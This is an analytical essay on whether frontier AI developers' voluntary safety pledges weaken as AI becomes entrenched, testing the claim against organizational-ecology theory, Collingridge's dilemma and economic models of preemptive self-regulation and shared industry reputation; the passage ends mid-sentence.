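# Does voluntary safety restraint at AI developers erode once the technology is entrenched?

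## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Voluntary restraint is a limit that a company places on its own conduct without a law requiring it. New industries often adopt such limits while customers, investors and governments are still deciding whether to trust them. Critics suspect that the limits weaken once the industry has become an established part of the economy. In artificial intelligence, this suspicion concerns the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have published promises about which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outside reviewers now accuse several of the companies of backing away from those promises.

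The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July review that graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* concluded from this that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, which is a good reason to check the grades against the companies' own documents. Even if the finding is correct, it would establish only that restraint has loosened, not that entrenchment is the cause, which the claim also requires.

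### The chain of reasoning

The argument is that a new industry lacks trust, so buyers may stay away, lenders may refuse to lend, and a legislature may ban the product outright. The firms therefore limit themselves to show that they deserve to exist. Once the industry is accepted, they have less reason to bear the burden of those limits, so they loosen them, either openly by rewriting them or quietly by ceasing to follow them.

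Any of these steps can fail. Firms may hold back because their own engineers fear the technology, in which case public acceptance would not remove their reason for restraint. Acceptance may never come. Habits and staff built around a precaution may outlast the motive for it. The claim depends most on the step in which the reason for restraint fades, because that step assumes an industry can keep the public's trust without the conduct that won it. If one bad accident could destroy that trust, an accepted industry would have as much reason to be careful as a new one, and perhaps more, since it has more to lose.

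Testing this claim requires defining several terms. Voluntary restraint means choosing not to do something the law allows, such as selling to military customers. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned such sales and gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026. Self-regulation means rules that firms in an industry set and police for themselves, alone or through a shared body, such as a trade association of chemical makers that writes a plant-safety code and expels members who ignore it. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards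 are not ready.

Erosion is a loosening of restraint, in written policy or in practice, that is not explained by evidence that the risk has fallen. It includes raising the capability level at which a developer must stop without a new test result to justify the change, but not dropping a precaution because two years of testing found no problems. Outsiders will often struggle to tell these cases apart, since the developer usually holds most of the test results.

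### Being needed and being trusted

Legitimacy is the general belief that an organization or industry is proper and acceptable. Its cognitive side is how much people take a kind of organization for granted, and its sociopolitical side is how much the public, officials and other powerful groups approve of it. Cigarette companies, for example, are familiar to everyone but approved of by few.

A technology is entrenched when so many people, firms and governments depend on it that removing or slowing it would be disruptive. A city whose suburbs, shops and hospitals are all built around car travel cannot ban cars next year, whatever its residents think of car makers. Entrenchment differs from legitimacy, which depends on what people believe, and either can rise without the other. Everyone may approve of a new vaccine before anyone relies on it, and customers may depend on a water company they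 dislike because they have no alternative.

The distinction splits the chain into two versions. In one, firms relax because they have won the trust they wanted. In the other, they relax because they no longer need that trust, since customers cannot leave and the government cannot shut them down. AI is a useful case for separating the two because its entrenchment and its public standing have moved in different directions.

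The number of people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, each week rose about twelvefold in three years. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had 100 million weekly users, as Brady (2023) reported in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. By the end of July 2026 the company had passed one billion active users, according to CTV News. In September its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), added 2.5 million businesses to that count in *The Work Now Within Reach*. At the start of December OpenAI put weekly users at about 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

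Revenue has grown faster. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning current sales scaled up to a full year, at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The investment-research firm Sacra puts it at $40 billion in July 2026. The company's computing capacity, measured by the electric power its machines draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The Next Web reported in 2026 that OpenAI had commitments to spend $600 billion on computing through 2030, a figure it had cut from $1.4 trillion earlier in the year.

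These numbers measure dependence only roughly, since a weekly user may lose very little by going back to a search engine. OpenAI's study of people on individual plans is a better measure. Friar reports that they sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The spending commitments may also be less binding than they look, because Friar describes contracts that leave room for adjustment and capital released in stages as demand appears. Chatbots as a whole may by now be very hard to remove while each company that makes them remains fairly easy to replace. The Next Web reports that OpenAI missed revenue targets in early 2026 as it lost ground to Google among consumers and to Anthropic in coding and business sales. A company that customers can replace still has reason to protect its reputation.

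Public opinion has moved in the opposite direction, at least in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents and excluded opt-in polls. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited adults was about two to one when Pew first asked in November 2021 and is now above five to one, though the comparison is a little loose because the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

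In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of respondents said AI is developing too fast, as Bull reported in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found in August that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on lawmakers, but that many use AI regularly, even for questions about health and household budgets. In early October, however, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. People evidently answer more favorably when asked whether they like something they use every week than when asked whether its spread worries them.

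So in late 2026 the industry is deeply entrenched and has growing cognitive legitimacy, but little public approval. If restraint has loosened anyway, that counts against the trust-based version of the chain, because firms cannot have relaxed in response to public trust they never won. One reply is that investors, corporate buyers and government agencies, rather than the public, decide whether a developer survives, and they may have accepted the industry long ago. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, since nobody polls those groups as regularly as the public.

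### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why entrenchment matters is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

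Controlling a technology late is hard mostly because other people have invested in it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology as it spreads, until whole constituencies have an interest in its continuing. Its plainest example is cars, which were on the road in their millions before anyone began to reduce their pollution. Cars did become cleaner, though, and the article's main point is that the tension between knowledge and control is real but far less disabling than the bare statement of it suggests. Regulators tend to fail in their first attempt or two and then catch up, provided that the harm has not become irreversible by then.

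Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as a law of nature either. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. It also shows that Collingridge criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling list several: keeping more than one technical option open, choosing designs that tolerate error, managing entrenchment deliberately, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

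All of this concerns control from outside. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted to give people normally excluded from innovation a say in its direction, at the incumbents' expense. The claim about voluntary restraint concerns what the incumbents do when nobody is forcing them. Collingridge's account gives one reason to expect their restraint to grow, because knowledge of the harms increases with use, and a company that knows more about its product's harms might take more care. For restraint to erode, the weakening of the company's motive has to outweigh the effect of that learning. If it does, the company loses its reason to hold back at about the time outsiders can no longer force it to.

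### Four other reasons why limits loosen

If developers loosen their safety restraints after the technology is entrenched, entrenchment may not be the cause. The cause may be competition, because a developer that keeps an expensive safeguard while its rivals skip it loses customers and staff. Developers may also have restrained themselves to head off legislation, then stopped when they came to think binding rules were unlikely. They may have learned that the risk was smaller than they feared. Or the restraint may have existed only in public statements. The timing of the change and which firms made it would differ depending on which explanation is right.

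| Cause | When limits should loosen | Which firms should loosen most |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | After dependence has grown, even if rivals, law and evidence hold still | Those that customers and governments would find hardest to replace |
| Competition | When a rival catches up or skips the safeguard, early or late in the industry's life | Firms in the closest races; a firm with a safe lead can hold out |
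| Fading regulatory threat | Soon after a bill dies or a government changes; the limits return if the threat does | All firms under the same government, at about the same time |
| Learning | After test results or a long safe record, and only for the risk in question | Every firm that has seen the evidence |
| Restraint that was never real | At the first costly test, whatever the date | Firms whose promises lacked measurable thresholds or outside checks |

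The Future of Life Institute's findings fit several explanations, which shows how hard it is to tell them apart. Some developers tied their weaker pause pledges to what competitors do, which points to competition. Five companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, as one would expect if the threat of regulation shapes what they publish. The reviewers also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, and that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. These findings suggest that restraint was weak from the start. A company's stated reason does little to settle which explanation is right, because blaming a rival is more comfortable than admitting that the company no longer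 needs to impress anybody.

The possible causes also affect one another. A government that depends on AI to run its own offices and on data centres for economic growth will hesitate to regulate, so entrenchment may itself weaken the threat of regulation. A weaker threat is a separate explanation only where it has an unrelated cause, such as an election fought on other issues. Success also attracts new competitors, a pattern organizational sociologists study as density dependence. In AI, users, revenue and model capability all rose between 2023 and 2026, so almost any of them can seem to explain a change in policy late in that period.

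Better evidence has to come from cases where the possible causes can be separated. An entrenched monopoly has no close rival, so if it loosens its limits, competition is not the cause. If entrenchment matters, firms that face the same rivals and the same law but differ in how replaceable they are should behave differently. Reversals are perhaps the most informative cases. If a new law or a bad accident brings restraint back while dependence stays high, then entrenchment at most allowed firms to relax and did not make them do it.

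### Why a list of examples cannot give a rate

The obvious way to test the claim is to collect industries that made early safety promises and count how many broke them. However, this sample would probably include too many broken promises. A safety code that collapses before a disaster becomes the subject of an inquiry, a book and business-school courses, while one that members follow for forty years receives little attention because nothing happened.

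Suppose, for illustration, that 100 industries adopted codes in their early years, that 20 let them collapse and 80 kept them, and that historians wrote about 90% of the collapses but only 10% of the survivals. A reader would then find 18 collapses and 8 survivals in the literature and conclude that about 69% of such codes fail, when the true figure is 20%.

The cases in the news when Collingridge was writing may have shaped his theory in a similar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the dilemma came mainly from the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, including studies of nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, and a longer history of the car. Over the following decades, fatal accidents in civil aviation kept declining, and the United States had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero.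 These records show how much a theory can depend on when it was written, but neither is a clean example of voluntary restraint surviving, because regulators oversaw both industries throughout.

The bias can also run in the other direction. An industry that behaved recklessly at the start may never have won acceptance, so no one can observe what it would have done afterward. Codes that a legislature later turned into law are also hard to classify, because the restraint survived but stopped being voluntary. The answer can change depending on whether a researcher counts them as survivals, counts them as failures or leaves them out. Estimating how often restraint erodes requires a list of industries or firms drawn up before anyone knows how they turned out, and a fixed rule for what counts as loosening. Historical cases without such a list can still show that erosion is possible and by what steps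 it happened.

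## Why might public acceptance make an industry less careful?

The most developed theory of how an industry becomes accepted comes from organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies whole populations of organizations, such as all the breweries or labour unions in a country. Ecologists assume that established organizations change slowly and with difficulty, so an industry changes mainly because new organizations open and old ones close. They therefore study these openings and closures, whereas much management research examines how a single company adapts to its surroundings.

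Researchers who study organizational populations reconstruct the full list of organizations from an industry's beginning, including the failures. This avoids the bias of studying only the firms that people remember. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) reports that Carroll and the sociologist Michael Hannan identified 2,149 American car makers between 1885 and 1981, along with more than 3,000 failed organized attempts to make cars. In very different industries, the number of organizations tends to rise slowly and erratically, then quickly, then level off and often fall. The number of American car makers peaked at almost 350 around 1910, and fewer than 50 remained in 1945.

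### How numbers bring acceptance and then competition

Ecologists explain the rise and levelling off with a theory called density dependence, which Hannan developed with John Freeman and later with Glenn Carroll. Density is the number of organizations in the population, N. When a kind of organization is new, investors are wary, customers and suppliers need educating, and staff are hard to recruit. Each additional organization eases these problems by making the kind more familiar, but the effect is large for the tenth firm and tiny for the three-hundredth. Each newcomer also adds more competition than the last one did, since ten firms form 45 possible pairs of rivals and a hundred form 4,950.

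In the mathematical version, legitimacy is proportional to N^a, with a between 0 and 1, and competition is proportional to exp(bN²), with b positive. Legitimacy encourages people to found organizations and competition discourages them, so the founding rate is proportional to legitimacy divided by competition:

founding rate ∝ N^a · exp(−bN²)

The logarithm of this expression is a·ln N − bN², and its slope is a/N − 2bN. The founding rate peaks where the slope is zero, at N = √(a/2b). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.0001, then a/2b is 2,500 and the peak is at 50 organizations. The founding rate is about 57% of its peak with 10 organizations, about 67% with 100, and 23% with 150.

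Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, wrote the founding rate as N^α·exp(βN²), with other influences such as immigration added to the exponent, and predicted that α would be positive and β negative. This is the same formula with b equal to −β, although they did not split it into a legitimacy term and a competition term. They tested it on the 479 national labour unions that American workers founded between 1836 and 1985. In their fullest model, α was 0.423 and β was −0.000021, so the founding rate peaked at about 100 unions, where it was roughly twice the rate with 10 unions.

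### How well the theory holds up

Other researchers have since tested the theory on newspapers, banks, hotels, day-care centres and many other populations. Most looked at failure rates, which should fall as a new kind of organization gains acceptance and rise again as competition takes over. *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004) collected 71 such tests and found that only eight significantly contradicted the theory. That count somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because American labour unions appear in it five times and another dozen results went against the theory without reaching statistical significance. Carroll blames most of the theory's failures on studies that miss an industry's early years, when legitimacy should matter most. The objection is fair, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

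A more serious weakness is that these tests do not measure legitimacy. Ecologists infer it when early growth leads to further growth, but this can happen for other reasons. For example, Hannan and Freeman themselves point out that existing organizations train the people who found new ones. Carroll replies that nobody can now measure what people took for granted a century ago, which is true but does not make the inference any stronger.

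*Organizational Form Emergence*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Bogaert, Boone and colleagues, found that density increases legitimacy on average, though the effect varies widely between populations. Density's effect on founding rates tended to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries, which the researchers attribute to simpler goals and more tangible products. *Better Together*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Lander and Heugens, added sociopolitical legitimacy, which ecologists had mostly treated as background. It found that this kind of approval strengthens the effect of density on foundings and reduces failures.

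The most important finding for voluntary restraint concerns old industries. In 1997 Hannan argued that density, the number of organizations in a population, has strong effects when the population is young and weaker ones as it ages. Carroll, describing an earlier version of the argument, gives two reasons. A kind of organization comes to seem natural simply because it has lasted, and over the years it builds ties with banks, suppliers, officials and others who come to assume its existence when they make their own plans. Its acceptance then no longer depends on how many such organizations there are. Estimates for five populations of European car makers supported the argument. In the United States the number of car makers fell by more than four-fifths after 1910, but people still took car makers for granted.

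So an industry may keep its acceptance for a long time without doing much to renew it. The claim that voluntary restraint erodes once a technology is entrenched depends on this. But this applies only to cognitive legitimacy, the acceptance that comes from familiarity, and a familiar industry can still lose the approval of voters and officials.

Acceptance also spreads beyond the firms that earned it. *Organizational Evolution in a Multinational Context* (Hannan, Carroll and colleagues, 1995) found that the legitimacy of car making in Belgium, France, Germany and Italy grew with the number of car makers in all of Europe, while competition depended on the number in each country. Britain did not fit the pattern. If acceptance is shared this widely, a firm can free-ride by benefiting from it while leaving the careful work to others.

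### How founders win acceptance

Density dependence theory treats acceptance as a by-product of growth in the number of firms. In *Fools rush in?*, Aldrich and Fiol (1994) argue that founders start out lacking both cognitive and sociopolitical legitimacy, and describe what they can do to win acceptance. The article is theoretical, but much later research on new industries builds on it.

A founder can make a venture seem less radical by using symbolic language and telling a consistent story about it. Together, founders in an industry can converge on a standard design, work through trade associations, strike compromises with neighbouring industries, help set up courses that teach the new field, and lobby. A shared safety code could serve several of these purposes, since it is a collective act that a trade association can advertise and lobbyists can show to a legislature. But founders can do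 most of these things without being careful, and an industry that won acceptance through familiar designs and good lobbying has no early restraint to lose.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) looks beyond the founding years to how organizations gain, maintain and repair legitimacy. It distinguishes cognitive legitimacy from pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the self-interest of the people judging, and moral legitimacy, which rests on their approval. If maintaining legitimacy takes work, firms cannot stop once they are accepted. But the work may depend on the kind of legitimacy. A company can maintain pragmatic legitimacy by staying useful to its customers, even if its moral legitimacy is low. This combination fits the surveys in which Americans say they distrust AI companies but regularly use their products.

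### The missing step

None of these theories predicts how carefully an accepted firm will behave. Density dependence predicts how often organizations open and close. Aldrich and Fiol, like Suchman, describe how organizations win and keep approval. The claim that a taken-for-granted firm takes less care is an inference, and it needs a mechanism that connects acceptance with conduct.

Public acceptance most plausibly makes an industry less careful by reducing scrutiny. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish "accepted" organizations, which people take for granted and rarely evaluate, from "debated" ones, which face open disagreement about their conduct or values. Accepted organizations have largely unquestioned freedom to pursue their activities, whereas outsiders monitor debated ones closely. Hannan and Freeman similarly argue that founders of new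 organizations have less need to justify themselves once organizations of that kind are common. A firm that adopted a precaution to answer outsiders' questions loses that reason to keep it once people stop asking.

An organization that one audience takes for granted may still face scrutiny from another, though. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of a long-standing food company that shoppers take for granted but a government agency inspects regularly. If the inspections are real, the shoppers' trust gives the company little room to become less careful. But Deephouse and colleagues also note that regulators may examine prominent and reputable organizations only as a formality. An outbreak of listeria, a food-borne infection, can change the company's status from accepted to debated, and people then start questioning it again.

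Under this scheme, frontier AI developers count as "debated", at least among the American public. Reduced scrutiny can therefore explain their looser safety pledges only if investors and business customers have stopped asking about safety.

Organizational ecology suggests that an accepted industry can also become less careful without any firm changing its behaviour. Carroll observes that new industries often resemble social movements, full of people devoted to a cause or a vision of a better future. His examples include telephones, newspapers, cars, credit unions and health maintenance organizations. Such founders may restrain themselves out of conviction. Once the industry is accepted, raising money and hiring staff become easier, so people without that conviction can enter too. The average firm then becomes less careful even if the founders all keep their promises. This may happen in AI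 too, but it cannot explain the changes that the Future of Life Institute reported, in which the same companies weakened their own pledges.

The formula also shows how easily one could mistake competition for acceptance. In the worked example, an extra organization raises the founding rate through legitimacy by a proportion of about a/N and lowers it through competition by about 2bN. With 10 organizations, the gain is 5% and the loss 0.2%. With 50, both are 1%. With 100, the gain is 0.5% and the loss 2%. Most of the growth in acceptance therefore comes before most of the growth in competition. If acceptance makes firms careless, they should start to become careless before the industry is crowded. If they start only once it is crowded, long after people have come to take the industry for granted, that looks more like a response to rivals.

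### Reasons to expect more care

The same theories also give reasons to expect an established firm to be more careful. It has more to lose than a new one, and any scandal involving it is bigger news. Deephouse and colleagues name Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as companies that collapsed after a scandal, but they also write that scandals mostly lead to lingering concerns, as at BP, Exxon and Union Carbide. Some customers refused to buy from BP and Exxon after their oil spills, but both companies survived. A large firm has more at stake, but it may also be more likely to survive an accident that would destroy a small one. Whether that makes it more careful depends on the costs of taking care and of having an accident.

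Structural inertia, the tendency of organizations to keep their basic features, is another reason to expect restraint to last. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) summarizes Hannan and Freeman's 1984 argument. Customers and investors favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organization has to reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes it hard to change. It becomes more inert as it ages, because its staff learn their roles and its partners come to rely on its habits. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) lists eight constraints on organizational change from the theory, including money already spent on equipment and specialized staff, vested interests inside the organization, and the risk of losing legitimacy.

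Inertia can also keep safety practices in place. A company that has hired a testing team, bought its equipment and told customers to expect its reports will find it awkward to abolish the team, even if nobody outside the company would now demand one. But inertia would preserve careless practices just as well, so it helps safety only where firms were careful at the start.

The evidence that inertia helps organizations survive is mixed. Early studies seemed to support the theory because they found that older organizations fail less often. But older organizations are usually also larger, and Haveman and David report that among New York credit unions, the older ones failed more often once researchers controlled for size. Studies of change support the theory better, since they generally find that change harms organizations, although it may help firms that were already doing badly.

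Inertia also protects some features more than others. One study that Haveman and David describe followed young high-technology firms in California. Those that changed their basic model of employment grew more slowly in market value and failed more often. Those that brought in a chief executive from outside also grew more slowly but were no more likely to fail. By analogy, a precaution should last longer if it is part of how the company does its main work, such as a test that every product must pass before release, than if it is only a paragraph in a published policy. Organizations that have changed before are also more likely to change again, because they have learned how. The first revision of a safety policy may therefore matter beyond what it changes, since it can make later revisions easier.

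### Policies that outlive the practice

A company can also keep a policy on paper but stop following it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. When the formal rules get in the way, managers let practice drift from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The rules are still useful because, as Meyer and Rowan write in a passage quoted by Deephouse and colleagues, adopting expected elements "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned".

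Published policies alone will not reveal some erosion, because an old safety code may remain unchanged after a company has stopped following it, or even if the company never followed it. This gap between policy and practice, called decoupling, can also appear before the public accepts a technology. A new firm that badly needs approval has the strongest reason to adopt an impressive policy and may have the least money to carry it out. A gap that has existed from the start is evidence that the restraint was never real, whereas entrenchment would have to open or widen the gap over time. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs records of practice from both the early and late years.

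Decoupling does not easily explain why some AI developers have openly rewritten their pledges. A company that could quietly ignore a promise would gain little by drawing attention to it. Rewriting it openly suggests that the old wording constrained the company, perhaps because employees or outside critics were comparing it with what the company did, or because lawyers worried about leaving a false statement in print.

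### A theory of counts and a field of giants

Ecologists developed the density dependence model for populations that can grow to dozens or hundreds of organizations, but the Future of Life Institute's index graded only nine AI companies. With the worked example's numbers, nine organizations would have less than half the legitimacy of fifty, and competition would reduce the founding rate by less than 1%. Neither figure fits an industry whose products people use every day and whose leading companies compete for the same customers.

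Critics of the theory have long complained that counting firms ignores their size. Carroll replies that later studies accounted for size and still found that the number of firms had an effect. But in Hannan and Freeman's own data, the number of American unions levelled off about 40 years before union membership began to grow explosively, so a count of unions would have missed most of the growth. For the same reason, a count of AI companies is the wrong measure of how entrenched AI has become.

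Counting every company that builds AI models, as Carroll would recommend, would give the theory a population of the right size. He warns against leaving out small firms, because a rule that excluded companies making fewer than ten cars a year would have dropped the early Buick, Olds and Packard companies. But including them all would explain little about safety restraint at the frontier, where the promises that matter come from a handful of firms.

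Other work in organizational ecology better fits an industry with only a handful of developers. Carroll describes a model by William Barnett in which large organizations can survive without outcompeting their rivals because surrounding institutions shield them from failure. Barnett's estimates for American brewers and telephone companies supported the model. Such protection is closer to entrenchment than density is, but this model also concerns survival and doesn't address whether a shielded firm spends less on safety.

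A company's origin also matters. Haveman and David report that makers of disk arrays, a type of data storage, mostly came from other industries and kept their old identities, so growth in their numbers did not make "disk-array maker" a recognized kind of company. Google and Meta likewise came to AI as accepted companies with other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to win acceptance as AI developers. If acceptance weakens restraint, Google and Meta should have promised less from the beginning, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have loosened their promises more as they grew. This comparison is rough because Google and Meta also had large businesses that an AI accident could damage, which gave them a reason for caution that the newer companies lacked.

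## When does restraint pay, and how does entrenchment change that?

A firm can drop a voluntary limit at any time, so it decides again whether to keep the limit with every budget and product launch. A firm that cares only about profit keeps the limit as long as doing so costs less than the expected loss from dropping it. That expected loss is the probability that dropping the limit leads to a bad consequence, such as a strict new law, multiplied by what the consequence would cost the firm.

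A firm's choice can change as its industry grows, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that a young firm's safety limit costs it 10 a year, and that dropping the limit would bring a 30% chance of rules costing 40. The expected loss from dropping it is 12, so the firm keeps the limit. Some years later, the firm is much larger. The limit now costs 30 because it holds up more valuable sales, and new rules would cost 100. But lawmakers have come to rely on the product, so the chance of new rules is only 10%. The expected loss is now 10, and the firm drops the limit. Then a serious accident raises the chance of new rules to 40% and the expected loss to 40, so the firm restores the limit.

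The firm dropped the limit because the chance of rules fell to 10%. Its growth alone had little effect. The firm breaks even when the chance of rules equals the cost of the limit divided by the cost of the rules, which is 25% in the early years and 30% later. If the chance of rules had stayed at 30%, the larger firm would have had no reason to prefer either course. Entrenchment raises both the cost of restraint and the amount the firm could lose, so its net effect depends on which grows faster and on how the chance of rules changes.

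The possible loss may also stop growing if the government would rescue the firm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". It requires a disaster large enough to bring in the government and an industry important enough to prop up. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition until more of the feared catastrophes can be ruled out, and is getting closer to meeting the second. But a government that responds to a disaster with a crackdown is less likely to offer a bailout, and Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies responsible got little government help. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, but the point about rescues does not depend on that proposal.

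### Doing just enough to keep regulation away

In the example, the chance of new rules simply rises and falls. In practice, somebody has to campaign for the rules, and a firm can influence whether a campaign is worthwhile. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this for polluting industries. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether organizing politically is worth the effort and expense. If they organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory cut. Finally, the firms make and sell their products.

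Voluntary cuts can prevent the campaign because they leave consumers less to gain from it. Once the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of organizing and lobbying, consumers won't campaign, so the firms cut only to that point. The firms do nothing if organizing is so expensive that consumers would never campaign. They may also do nothing if it is very cheap, because preventing a campaign would take such large cuts that they would rather fight one.

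Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduced the idea to a short formula. A law would require an amount of restraint M. An advocacy group must spend k to campaign for it, and a proposed law passes with probability p. If the industry has already adopted an amount V, the group can expect to gain p(M − V) by campaigning. It stays out if this is no more than k, so the least restraint that keeps it out is

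V = M − k/p

Lyon and Maxwell set M at 0.5 and assume that the cost of restraint is the square of its level. Preventing the campaign therefore costs the industry V², while doing nothing and risking the law costs it pM² on average. The table shows the results for a campaign cost of 0.05.

| Chance that the law passes | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that restraint | Expected cost of risking the law | What the industry does |
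|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0, since nobody campaigns | Nothing |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Restrains itself a little |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Nothing, and risks the law |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Restrains itself a lot |

A stronger threat therefore does not always produce more restraint. At a 50% threat, restraint would require the industry to give up most of what the law would demand, while still having an even chance of escaping the law altogether. This gap in restraint at intermediate threat levels disappears if campaigning is expensive enough. But when the threat is already weak, weakening it further does reduce restraint, which falls to zero if the threat drops from 15% to 5%.

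Entrenchment could affect every term in the formula. A legislature that depends on the industry is less likely to pass the law, which lowers p. Campaigners must overcome opposition from more customers, employees and investors with a stake in the product, which raises k. Both changes reduce the restraint that the industry needs. But a widely used product can do more harm, so a law might require more, which raises M. Widespread use can also lower k by making campaigning easier, if it gives more people a reason to be angry.

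Both models assume that the firm cannot reverse its restraint. Maxwell and colleagues give the examples of a cleaner process built into a factory and a logging company that sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees. A published safety policy is much easier to reverse. A company could adopt one while a bill is pending and rewrite it after the bill fails. Campaigners who expect this have less reason to stop pushing for the bill, so a promise that is easy to withdraw should protect the company less from the start. Such a promise should also change with the threat of regulation more than a process built into a factory does.

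The evidence for the theory comes mostly from a period when the threat of regulation was growing. Maxwell and colleagues studied American releases of 17 then-unregulated toxic chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, after the federal government began to require companies to publish their emissions. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. This fits the model, but conservation groups can also hurt a company through boycotts and bad publicity, without any new law. The data also cannot show whether companies would have let their emissions rise again if the threat had faded.

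Some companies restrain themselves even when regulation looks remote. Lyon and Maxwell mention 28 large companies that promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006, although the Bush administration had rejected mandatory limits. They suggest that companies may not know how costly a campaign would be for their opponents. In their model, this uncertainty can lead an industry to do enough to deter even the best-organized opponent, but under other assumptions it leads the industry to do less. We therefore cannot predict from a weak threat alone that a particular firm will abandon its limits.

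### When one firm's accident hurts them all

The discussion so far has treated the industry as one firm. Real firms make separate decisions, but the public often judges them together. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons", a reputation that all the firms share and any of them can damage. Barnett and King later tested the idea in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), which gives the example of contaminated spinach that hurt sales of salad from companies that had nothing to do with it. Officials can also treat firms alike. The United States government could not tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

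Barnett and King studied how 92 plant accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies over the following five days. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1%. The effect became negligible once the industry had a joint safety code, called Responsible Care. These effects are small, and accidents explain only 1–2% of the variation in share prices. But the companies that had the accidents lost only about 1% themselves, on average over the whole period, so in the years after Bhopal much of the damage from an accident fell on companies that could not have prevented it.

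This leads to free-riding. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and saves the industry 20 by protecting its reputation. A monopolist would pay for it. In an industry of ten equal firms, each firm gains only 2 from its own precaution, so none pays. If all ten took the precaution, each would spend 5 and gain 20, but each would do better still by letting the other nine pay.

When firms are unequal, some can gain from paying for restraint even if nobody else does. With these numbers, any firm that bears more than a quarter of the damage to the industry's reputation will pay, because it gains more than 5. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the reputation of chemicals that it would join a safety code whatever smaller firms did. General Electric also made large amounts of chemicals but had less at stake, because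 the public did not think of it as a chemical company.

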